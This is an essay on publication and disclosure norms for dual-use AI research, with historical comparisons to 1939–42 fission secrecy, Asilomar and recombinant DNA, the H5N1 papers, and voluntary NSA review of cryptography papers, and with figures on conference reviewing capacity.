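# Responsible disclosure and publication norms in AI research

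## What are publication norms, and what does AI research publish?

A publication norm is a shared expectation in a research community about what its members publish, when, in how much detail and to whom. Journals and conferences write down some of these expectations, but many are habits. In artificial intelligence (AI), the dominant norm is openness. Researchers expect one another to share advances so that others can check and build on them. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) credits early leaders of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, with deliberately creating that expectation. One sign of the norm's strength is the 2018 backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new closed-access journal (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*).

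Openness becomes awkward with dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but produces results that could also be used to do harm. Voice cloning, for example, helps with translating speech and editing audio, but it also lets a fraudster phone someone in the voice of a relative. Publishing such work creates an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information, such as a working method for cloning a voice.

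*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) adapts a typology by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to classify the ways information from machine learning research can be hazardous. A product hazard is software that people can use for harm as it is, so it mostly helps those with little skill or weak motivation. A data hazard is detailed material, such as training data or a trained model, that helps people who have some technical ability but no access to top researchers. An attention hazard is the mere idea that something is possible, which helps people who hadn't thought of it. Keeping quiet limits an attention hazard, but it can also delay defenses. For example, telephone companies may do nothing about faked caller numbers until the public starts to worry about cloned voices.

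Computer security has a settled practice for handling flaws, called coordinated disclosure or, often, responsible disclosure. The person who finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes after an agreed time. For example, someone who discovers a hole in a web browser informs the browser's maker and waits for the repair. Partnership on AI, an organisation that convenes companies, researchers and civil-society groups, sees a difficulty in applying this practice to AI. Realistic fake video exploits a weakness in human eyesight, which has no maintainer to notify. Researchers who work on detecting fakes might deserve a warning, but anyone can claim to be one.

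### From draft to public

If a university team finds a way to clone a voice from a few seconds of recording, at first only the team and anyone they show the draft to will know. At a company, someone else may review the work at this point, but a university team may face no such step. Ovadya and Whittlestone quote a 2019 statement in which Google said it reviews research for potential abuse before making it available, weighing the scale of benefit and harm, how unusual the work is, and what could reduce the harm. Partnership on AI describes possible internal reviews ranging from a checklist for a single researcher to an approval process with several stages.

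The team can then post a preprint, a paper made public before peer review or without it. Many AI preprints go to arXiv, a free server launched in 1991, where volunteer experts quickly check each submission. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the job, a moderator who finds a paper acceptable does nothing and the paper goes up. Moderators step in when a paper is in the wrong category or falls short as scholarship. Their role does not include judging whether someone could misuse the result.

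The volume of submissions leaves little room for a slower check anyway. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reported 40,363 submissions to arXiv across all subjects in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. Part of the growth comes from AI tools that make research faster. arXiv responded by limiting how much each author may submit, but it still received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). In computer science, arXiv now requires proof of peer-reviewed acceptance by a journal or conference for review articles and position papers, but not for ordinary research such as a paper on voice cloning. The Decoder reported that the rule followed a flood of review articles and position papers, many of them AI-generated.

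The paper next goes to a conference such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. These are the main venues in AI, and they review full papers much as journals do in other fields. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September for decisions, about twenty weeks later. NeurIPS's handbook (2026) allows authors to post preprints under their own names in the meantime, though the conference may treat aggressive advertising of a paper under review as a violation. According to *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), over a quarter of submissions to ICML in 2023 were on arXiv before the submission deadline, and over half were there before the authors received their reviews. Those shares may have changed since, but many papers are public before reviewers have reached a decision.

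Peer reviewers are often the first outsiders whose job is to read a paper closely. For its 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people. Reviewers mostly judge whether the work is sound, new and worth presenting. A much smaller group considers ethics. NeurIPS (2025) had 641 ethics reviewers for 21,575 submissions, and they comment on papers that a reviewer has flagged for ethics review. ICLR rejected 8,408 papers in 2026. Rejected authors miss out on a prestigious publication, but their preprints can stay online. arXiv treats an announced paper as part of the permanent record and keeps the original submission even after a withdrawal.

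Researchers release code, data and model weights separately from the paper. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run and alter it. NeurIPS encourages but does not require authors to submit code for the reviewers, who must keep it confidential. To make the files public, authors upload them themselves, typically to GitHub for code and Hugging Face for models. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms of Major AI Conferences*, call this the standard recommended practice but point out that it may create a legal problem. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that researchers build and use solely for science, but offering a model for download, even free of charge, may count as placing it on the market, which the exemption does not cover. On their reading, the law distinguishes between studying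 a model and publishing one, which AI researchers rarely do.

Publicity can come at any point. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that researchers promote some results more than others and choose which audiences to reach. For an attention hazard, those choices could matter more than anything in the paper.

### What, when and to whom

Authors therefore decide more than whether to publish. Whittlestone and Ovadya break publication norms into five questions: what options for release exist, when each is appropriate, what process is used to choose among them, who takes part, and who manages and pays for the process. They divide the options by content, timing and distribution (the audience). The table lists the choices Ovadya and Whittlestone give under each.

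| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Content | A system that runs as it stands; a system that others can modify; source code; training data; a trained model; a paper or concept, in more or less detail; ideas for harmful uses |
| Timing | At once; on a date fixed in advance; after periodic reviews of the risk; after an outside event, such as another group's replication; in stages, from weaker to stronger versions |
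| Audience | Everyone, with more or less publicity; anyone whose request the authors approve; people and organisations that have passed an audit for a given safety level; trusted research groups with a shared repository |

Authors can combine these freely. The voice-cloning team might post the paper at once, give the code to people who build detectors, and keep the weights private. "Face2Face" describes a method for changing a person's expressions in video, but the team kept the code private. In a staged release, a team publishes a system in steps, from less to more capable versions, while watching for misuse. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019. Tiered access makes the more hazardous parts of a work available only to vetted people.

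Authors can also release each component to different degrees. For example, Partnership on AI says that training code for a single graphics processor offers far less scope for misuse than code that scales easily to hundreds. Authors can release a dataset large enough for others to evaluate the results but too small to train a strong system. They can also offer the model through an online interface, where the owner keeps the weights and can limit how heavily anyone uses it.

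Timing differs from the other two choices because, as Crootof points out, authors can later publish what they withhold today but cannot recall what they have released. If they wait, however, a rival may publish first and take the credit. Partnership on AI has suggested that authors could publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string computed from its text. The hash does not reveal the paper's contents, but authors can later use it to prove that they had the paper when they published the hash.

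Authors don't always decide alone what to release, and a laboratory's norm of caution achieves little if a publication venue penalizes it. Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical team that decides its training data would be irresponsible to release, and then has its paper rejected by a conference that requires all data to be public.

AI papers are much more open than they were, though less open than the field's reputation suggests. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers empirical papers at five AI conferences. The share documenting both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, while the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. About a third of the 2024 papers therefore still lacked at least one. Counts of code alone vary widely. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) puts public code at around half of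 papers at leading venues and mentions another count, for 2024, of just 20%. The counts probably differ partly because they included different papers and used different definitions of available code. The same paper also found that many papers released training code but no trained weights, so a reader would have to pay to train the model again.

These omissions make results harder to reproduce. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* relies on earlier replication work by Gundersen and colleagues, in which results held up for 86% of papers that shared code and data but only 33% of those that shared data alone. Missing code would presumably also hinder someone trying to use the research for fraud.

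AI researchers already withhold things routinely, but seldom because of possible harm. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, the usual reasons are practical and commercial. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that the most capable systems are increasingly kept confidential by companies. It argues that undetected errors in AI safety research are themselves a danger, so researchers should release data, model checkpoints and evaluation tools from the outset. Anyone proposing restraint has to address this argument, as well as the possibility that a company will describe ordinary trade secrecy as responsibility.

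### Harm during research and harm from results

An AI study can harm people before it has any results, for example by underpaying the annotators who label training data, exposing private details in a dataset, or experimenting on a company's users without their consent. One part of the NeurIPS code of ethics covers such harms, with rules on minimum pay, consent and privacy. For studies that involve people directly, NeurIPS tells authors to follow their institution's procedure, which often means going through an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. In a separate part on the consequences of research, NeurIPS asks authors to consider whether their technology could injure people, open security holes, support discrimination or help someone impersonate a public figure.

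The two kinds of harm can occur separately. The voice-cloning team could pay every speaker well, obtain signed consent, store the recordings safely and satisfy its IRB, and still give fraudsters a better tool. The victims of the fraud took no part in the study, and nobody could have asked for their consent because nobody knew who they would be. Whether they are harmed depends on what strangers do after publication. An IRB reviews the treatment of participants, usually before the work starts, so it is badly placed to catch this. Some cases involve both kinds of harm. A collection of faces gathered without permission wrongs the people in it, and its release may also help others build surveillance systems. But publication norms mainly address harm from results, since that is the harm that depends on what authors release.

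### Two meanings of "early stage"

AI research dates from the 1950s, and the 2026 NeurIPS conference is the fortieth, but practices for handling harmful results are recent. People who argue over rules for AI research often call the field early-stage, which is true only of these practices. In 2018, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Miles Brundage and colleagues raised the idea of assessing risk before publication. A year later Crootof found only a few ethical guidelines that even acknowledged a case for limited release, and quoted the researcher Stephen Merity on responsible disclosure: "None of us have any consensus on what we're doing".

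New practices need rules that are easy to revise, because there is little record of which ones work. Whittlestone and Ovadya therefore wanted conferences and laboratories to try different approaches and share what they learned. But the habits around these practices are old, and careers in AI already depend on fast, open publication. According to Partnership on AI, a talented young researcher is therefore likely to choose an employer without a risk review, because publishing everything is better for the CV. The longer the field waits, the more such habits any new rule will have to displace.

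"Early stage" can also mean that the most dangerous capabilities are still to come. Ovadya and Whittlestone treat this as a disagreement about future needs. People who expect much more advanced and potentially harmful systems soon have reason to build careful procedures now, regardless of how much harm AI does today. Others see this as wasted effort because they doubt that such systems are near, that they will be dangerous, or that restricting release would help. AI has advanced enormously since they wrote in 2019, so doubts about the pace now look much weaker, but doubts about whether restriction works remain.

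The case for moving early is that release is irreversible and that it takes time to find experts, vet recipients and agree on who decides. A laboratory that starts this work after it has a dangerous result will probably be too late. But rules written in advance rely on guesses about the danger, and Crootof warns that a strict precautionary principle would stop useful work along with the harmful. This is a strong objection to broad restrictions on publishing, but a weaker one to the kind of review Partnership on AI suggests, which would clear low-risk papers quickly and keep the slow scrutiny for the rest.

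## How did nuclear physics, biology and cryptography come to restrain publication?

People who want AI researchers to check results for harm often point out that other sciences already do so. They usually mean nuclear physics, biology and sometimes cryptography, the study of codes. An older version of the comparison appears in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, where the mathematician Susan Landau wrote that physicists lost their freedom from government control with Los Alamos, where the United States designed the atomic bomb, that biologists lost theirs in 1976, and that mathematicians kept theirs until the US codebreaking agency took an interest in them. The three histories differ in who imposed the restraint and in whether it applied to papers at all.

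### Nuclear physics

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that if a neutron could make an atomic nucleus give off two particles, the process might lead to an enormously powerful chain reaction. By 1935, according to the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret*, he was proposing that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also considered secrecy alien to science.

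In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. A chain reaction would be possible if each split, or fission, released enough neutrons to cause more. Leo Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep this possibility secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions.

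Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. He recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he proposed that nobody publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. He told Joliot-Curie to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on anything, but weeks went by without one. In March the French group reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, talked a reluctant Fermi into asking the journal to hold them. Szilard's circle then cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had been first, but journals would delay printing until it was clear that no harm would follow.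 Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

The plan nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he went along with the plan, and so did a competing group in Washington. Szilard's circle also recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly every important American physics paper.

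Joliot-Curie refused. His group first answered that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from the Washington group's experiments. They were mistaken, as the Washington group had seen only a harmless side effect of fission. Szilard explained this the next day, but Joliot-Curie still decided to publish. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* that predated the full agreement. Weart, who had access to the French group's papers and recollections, found several other reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues doubted that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they could tell, by two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group.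 They needed to be first in order to raise money for work on nuclear power. They also expected any privately circulated manuscripts to reach Germany anyway.

On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries then started official research programmes.

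After war broke out in September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. American physicists mostly kept publishing, since their country was neutral. The US government had a uranium committee, but it left secrecy to the physicists. Szilard told its chairman that a young physicist without a reputation should get some compensation for giving up publishing, and suggested a special fund. Nothing came of this, so he dealt with papers one at a time. He held back his own calculations for a reactor and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis. At Columbia, the physicist George Pegram asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons.

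The carbon measurement may have been the most valuable secret. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon would absorb too many, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

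A general system came only in mid-1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, joined a publications committee of the National Research Council and, on his own initiative, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would read them by post, clear the harmless ones and circulate the rest to a few people, with a promise of eventual publication under the original date. While he was recruiting editors, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Berkeley describing the first step towards making plutonium, a bomb material. The Berkeley physicists had not seen the connection to fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and within weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, although it had no legal power and the government was not involved. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told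 Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but no longer did now that France was falling.

According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Soviet physicists noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act.

The physicists' own scheme lasted about two years, until the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, took control of information, materials and staff in June 1942. After the war, the Atomic Energy Act made whole categories of nuclear information "born secret", meaning classified from the moment someone thinks of it until an official releases it. The Soviet Union still built both fission and fusion bombs within a few years, with help from wartime spies. Even with this law, the government has struggled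 to contain information held by private citizens. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes how a federal court in 1979 stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about bomb design. The government dropped the case after someone else published the information.

### Biology

Biologists went further than Szilard and paused the experiments themselves. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different organisms into recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues feared that this might spread antibiotic resistance to dangerous bacteria or put cancer genes into harmless ones. The work needed only ordinary laboratory benches, often in cities. In 1974 the group published an open letter asking researchers to pause such experiments until someone had assessed the risks, and most complied.

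By the time the letter appeared, the National Academy of Sciences had asked the group to advise the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. In February 1975 a larger group, almost all life scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They recommended extending the pause and proposed a framework for assessing risks and containing experiments. In June 1976 their proposals became the basis of official guidelines for NIH-funded researchers.

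Asilomar is the standard example of scientists governing themselves, but Issues in Science and Technology argues that scientists played only a small part. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, opened a public hearing on whether to allow recombinant DNA research in the city. A local review board met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. The city's February 1977 ordinance went beyond the federal requirements by adding a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Several other cities held similar debates. The research stayed in Cambridge, which became one of the centres of the biotechnology industry.

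The guidelines have lasted nearly fifty years. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards, including natural pathogens, and cut paperwork for low-risk work. The comment period closed on 19 October. Under the draft, an institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its biohazard research, whoever pays for it. But these rules govern containment, and biologists who follow them are free to publish their results.

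In 2011 a dispute arose over publication itself. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. They had already submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* when the US government referred the papers to its biosecurity advisory board. In December the board asked the journals to print the conclusions but remove the details that would let someone repeat the work. This was a form of tiered access, since researchers with a good reason would still receive the full version. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or getting the details to them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six on Fouchier's. Both papers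 appeared in full within three months.

Flu researchers had meanwhile paused their experiments voluntarily. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed in January 2013, a month before the US government released new rules for such work. The pause gave officials time to write rules, but the attempt to redact the papers came too late. The teams had finished the work and announced that the virus existed, so the attention hazard already existed.

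Since then, US policy has focused on what research the government will fund. A 2012 policy introduced oversight of dual-use research in the life sciences, a 2014 policy gave universities their own duties, and 2017 guidance covered potential pandemic pathogens. In 2024 the White House overhauled these rules. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more experiments would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal that many scientists had criticised. Universities prepared for the new rules to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, an executive order directed the White House science office to revise or replace them within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The deadline had passed without a new policy when Reason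 (2025) covered the subject in September.

The U.S. government released the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers experiments that make a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. An information hazard can count as one of these consequences.

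Researchers applying for federal money must state in writing whether their project might qualify. If it might, a committee at their institution analyses the risks and benefits, and a single national review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. This body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their project raises no concern. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

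The policy is much weaker on publication. Authors must describe their precautions and the status of the review if a journal asks them to flag research of this kind. Editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than normal peer review. The funding terms have more force, because the plan a researcher agrees to follow can require warning a journal before submission and can limit information sharing in other ways.

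As of December 2026, much of this system is still being set up. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the implementation date, but universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 order's suspension of funding for potentially dangerous work continues until the agencies have issued guidance and the review system is in place.

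Microbiologists also disagree about what should be restricted. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, is unsure what the policy will do. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying the possible outcomes "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

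### Cryptography

In cryptography, governments had most of the knowledge until university researchers broke their monopoly. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reads foreign communications and protects American ones, so it had reason to dislike public research on codes, because foreign governments might adopt stronger codes or learn about weaknesses in American ones.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published "New Directions in Cryptography", which introduced the principles behind modern encryption. They had used no classified material, but the NSA regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's work and warned that papers on codes might violate arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists discovered that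 he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, said that Meyer had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed.

A Stanford lawyer advised Hellman that he could legally publish, but that if a court found him guilty, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students were due to present papers at a conference that October, but after talking to their families they let him present for them. The government took no action. But when George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face up to two years in prison. It gave no justification, and withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

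An internal NSA panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask researchers to cooperate. He sought a law first, but the proposal failed immediately. The Justice Department had also concluded, in a 1978 memo that Pierce cites, that using the arms export rules to stop private researchers from disclosing their own ideas about codes was unconstitutional. That left Inman with the option of asking researchers to cooperate.

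In 1980 the American Council on Education convened a nine-member study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the scheme they chose. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would promptly return it with any proposed cuts or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals remained free to ignore the process. The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearance and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the agency needed. Davida, a member, dissented even from the voluntary scheme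 because he expected it to lead to a compulsory one.

Accounts conflict on how well the scheme worked. Wallerstein reported that about 46 papers had gone through it by 1982. The NSA objected to only two, and everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases were resolved. Pierce argued two years later that the scheme had failed because researchers had "all but officially ignored" it, but he took that phrase from a 1982 book, published when the scheme had barely started. The count is better evidence, and 46 papers is a lot for a field that then published fewer than 100 a year. But some of their authors may not have needed the scheme, since MIT already routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA.

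The NSA was also dissatisfied. It feared that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, because a journal could be preparing a manuscript for print while the agency was still reading it. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that review continued for about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Businesses needed encryption, and far more people were working on it than any such scheme could keep track of.

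By then the NSA had found other ways to influence the field. It pressed for a weaker national encryption standard, and it reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the academic work. But nobody knows at the proposal stage what the research will find. The NSA approved a grant to Ronald Rivest of MIT, who used the money to help develop RSA, one of the most important encryption systems. In its internal history, the agency complained that his proposal was too general for reviewers to notice the threat.

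Inman had feared that foreign governments would adopt the new codes, but they did so more slowly than he expected, and he now thinks that weak encryption at home was the greater danger. He said that if he faced the same decision again, he would want to know how soon researchers could make strong systems available. Hellman turned out to be right, but he is uneasy about his own part. He said that in the heat of the dispute he had followed his ego instead of working out what was right.

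### How established are these norms?

The table splits biology in two, because the early restraint on recombinant DNA and the later rules on pathogens worked differently.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Stage | Sanction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–42 | Possible bomb on the eve of war | Physicists and journal editors | Finished papers | None | The state took over and made secrecy law |
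| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Fear of dangerous new microbes | Biologists, then NIH and city councils | Before experiments | At first none; later funding terms and local law | Guidelines still in use, with a replacement in draft |
| Pathogens, from 2011 | Flu virus that spread between ferrets | Advisory board and journals, then federal agencies | Submitted papers, then mainly funding proposals | None on the papers; now loss of funding | Papers appeared in full; funding rules still disputed |
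| Cryptography, from 1977 | University research the NSA wanted secret | Authors, on the NSA's advice | Papers on submission | None within the scheme | Lapsed after about a decade |

Other sciences have only partly established publication norms. Nuclear classification, the longest-lasting restraint on publication, is imposed by law. The longest-lasting rules made by researchers, those from Asilomar, govern experiments, not publication. Cryptographers tried a voluntary review of each paper, which is much closer to what reformers want from AI researchers, but the practice faded away. Computer security has a lasting norm of coordinated disclosure, but it only delays publication.

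Voluntary restraint has sometimes worked. Pierce reviewed several American attempts outside science. A press censorship scheme in the First World War largely failed because newspapers outside the scheme printed the information. In 1954 the Commerce Department asked businesses to stop sending unclassified strategic data abroad, with little success. But during the Second World War editors generally followed a narrow code listing the kinds of military information to leave out. Breit's committee shared the advantages of a narrow subject and a war that made the reason for restraint obvious.

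Threats can restrain publication faster than requests, but they also block a lot of harmless research. In August 1982, three government departments used the arms export rules to force more than a hundred unclassified papers out of a conference on optical engineering. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials could apply those rules to scientific meetings inside the United States because foreigners might attend.

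Biology's rules keep changing, but the field has institutions that researchers can consult. A virologist with a worrying result can usually take it to a biosafety committee, and the 2026 policy requires institutions to name a contact for the most dangerous work. Most AI researchers have nobody equivalent to ask, so people who hold up biology as a model for AI are right on this narrower point.

### What these fields had that AI lacks

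All of these efforts were easier because few people were involved. In early 1939 only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were running the crucial experiment on neutrons, and one editor saw most of the important American papers. Even so, one refusal was enough to defeat Szilard's plan. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, so Wallerstein doubted that its scheme would suit larger fields. AI research is far larger than either field was, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so an agreement among them might look more like the one Szilard wanted. These companies are rivals, though, much as the French and American physicists were.

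Controlling physical materials gave governments a second line of defence. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium, and the Manhattan Project controlled these materials as well as the information. Biology is gaining a similar control. Harvard Medical School's policy bulletin *Immediate* notes that from July 2027 federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. However, researchers showed in 2025 that AI-designed toxins could get past some screening software. The expensive chips needed to train large AI models are a partial equivalent, but they do much less to stop someone who downloads a finished model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

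The danger was also easier to see in physics and biology. American physicists accepted censorship as German troops overran France, and an escaped microbe could have infected the biologists themselves or their neighbours. In cryptography, only the NSA could see the harm, and the agency could not fully explain it without revealing secrets. AI falls in between. Fraud with cloned voices is visible but hard to trace to any one paper, and the worst harms people fear from AI have not happened.

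Biology's rules depend mainly on the NIH's power as a funder to set conditions for a university's entire research programme, which few universities could afford to refuse. Even in biology, the 2026 policy cannot yet stop dangerous work at a company that takes no federal money. Funding conditions would cover even less of AI research, because companies pay for much of it themselves. The U.S. government also exempted purely computational work from the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. A team without such ties could use AI to design a more dangerous virus, and the ban would apply only when someone sought federal money to make it.

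## Why did AI research not develop similar rules?

The size of AI research and its sources of funding and materials only partly explain why it lacks harm checks, and people who study the field offer several other explanations. Computer security is a useful test of these explanations because it is also a branch of computing with many of the same freedoms, yet its researchers settled on a practice for handling dangerous findings.

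### Ethics committees protect participants

Most American research universities already had an IRB, but IRBs exist to protect human subjects, not everyone whom research might harm. US regulations define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. National Academies Press' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* dates this wording to 1981. A team that trains a voice-cloning model on public recordings may have no human subjects, in which case an IRB has nothing to review.

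When a study does have subjects, the committee weighs the risks to them against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge. Under the same rule, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), the committee should not consider "possible long-range effects" of applying a study's findings, according to the eCFR, the government's online regulations. The rule gives effects on public policy as an example, so the drafters may have wanted to stop committees from blocking studies with politically awkward conclusions. Some universities apply the limit to benefits as well as risks, as University of Nevada, Reno does in *370. Assessing Reasonableness of Risks in Relation to Benefits*.

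Some researchers assume that their institutional review board (IRB) considers more than it does. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities, and several said they relied on the IRB to alert them to harmful consequences. One thought that it "eliminates most of the foreseeable negative effects". Others recognized its limits, and one pointed out that many AI projects never reach an IRB because they have no human participants.

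In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, SACHRP, the US health department's advisory committee on human research, recommended that IRBs also identify and minimise risks to living people who are not subjects but whom the research may endanger. That would cover a pedestrian near a self-driving car being tested, but probably not someone defrauded by a reader of the voice-cloning paper, because that harm comes from applying the paper's findings.

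This explains why IRBs missed the harms of AI research, but not why AI researchers never set up a different committee. Biologists work under the same rule and have biosafety committees alongside their IRBs. The rule is also American, while AI research is worldwide.

### There is no gate

Biosafety committees have power because a biologist needs a laboratory, and usually a grant, before work can begin. Many AI researchers can start without asking anyone and post a preprint without anyone checking it for misuse. Leading companies often skip peer review. According to *Rejoinder* (2026), a paper on reviewing in machine learning, much of the research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic appears in reports that are too time-sensitive for peer review.

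One researcher whom Do and colleagues interviewed had released a paper with an online demonstration, expecting the few visitors that a research prototype usually gets. The public sent it over a million adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. The researcher spent nights debugging the system and answering critics on Twitter, and eventually issued a public disclaimer. A ten-minute review by an outsider might have prevented some of this, but nothing requires such a review before release.

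American fission research also had no licensing in 1940, but Gregory Breit used journal editors as a gate because physicists needed journals to reach their readers. AI researchers depend on a few websites in the same way, and arXiv's rule on review articles shows that a preprint server can impose conditions when its managers see a reason to. The lack of a gate mostly explains why a rule would be easy to evade, and is a weaker explanation of why so few people tried to write one.

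### Volume and speed

A harm check needs people to do it, and AI conferences are already short of reviewers. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The conference had 20,518 reviewers that year, fewer than one per paper, though each paper needs several reviews. The chairs warned that recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced reviewers, and that even experienced ones struggle with topics whose experts are only starting to form a community. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end arguments with authors.

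Submissions to large AI conferences have kept rising. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports 30,709 NeurIPS submissions in 2026, 42% more than the year before, and predicts more than 60,000 for ICLR 2027. AAAI received over 30,000 for 2026, about twice as many as for 2025. ICLR now caps submissions at 20 per author, and the computer vision conference CVPR at 25. Conferences also ask for a reviewer from among each paper's authors, but about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions came without one.

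These figures show why a harm check would be hard to staff today, but not how the gap arose. NeurIPS submissions fell to 9,122 in 2021, so all the growth in these figures came after the debate over publication norms had begun. Conferences may find a way around the shortage of reviewers. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), AAAI gave an AI-generated review to all 22,977 papers that reached full review for 2026. The pilot covered technical reviewing, but a similar system could presumably flag possible harms for a person to examine.

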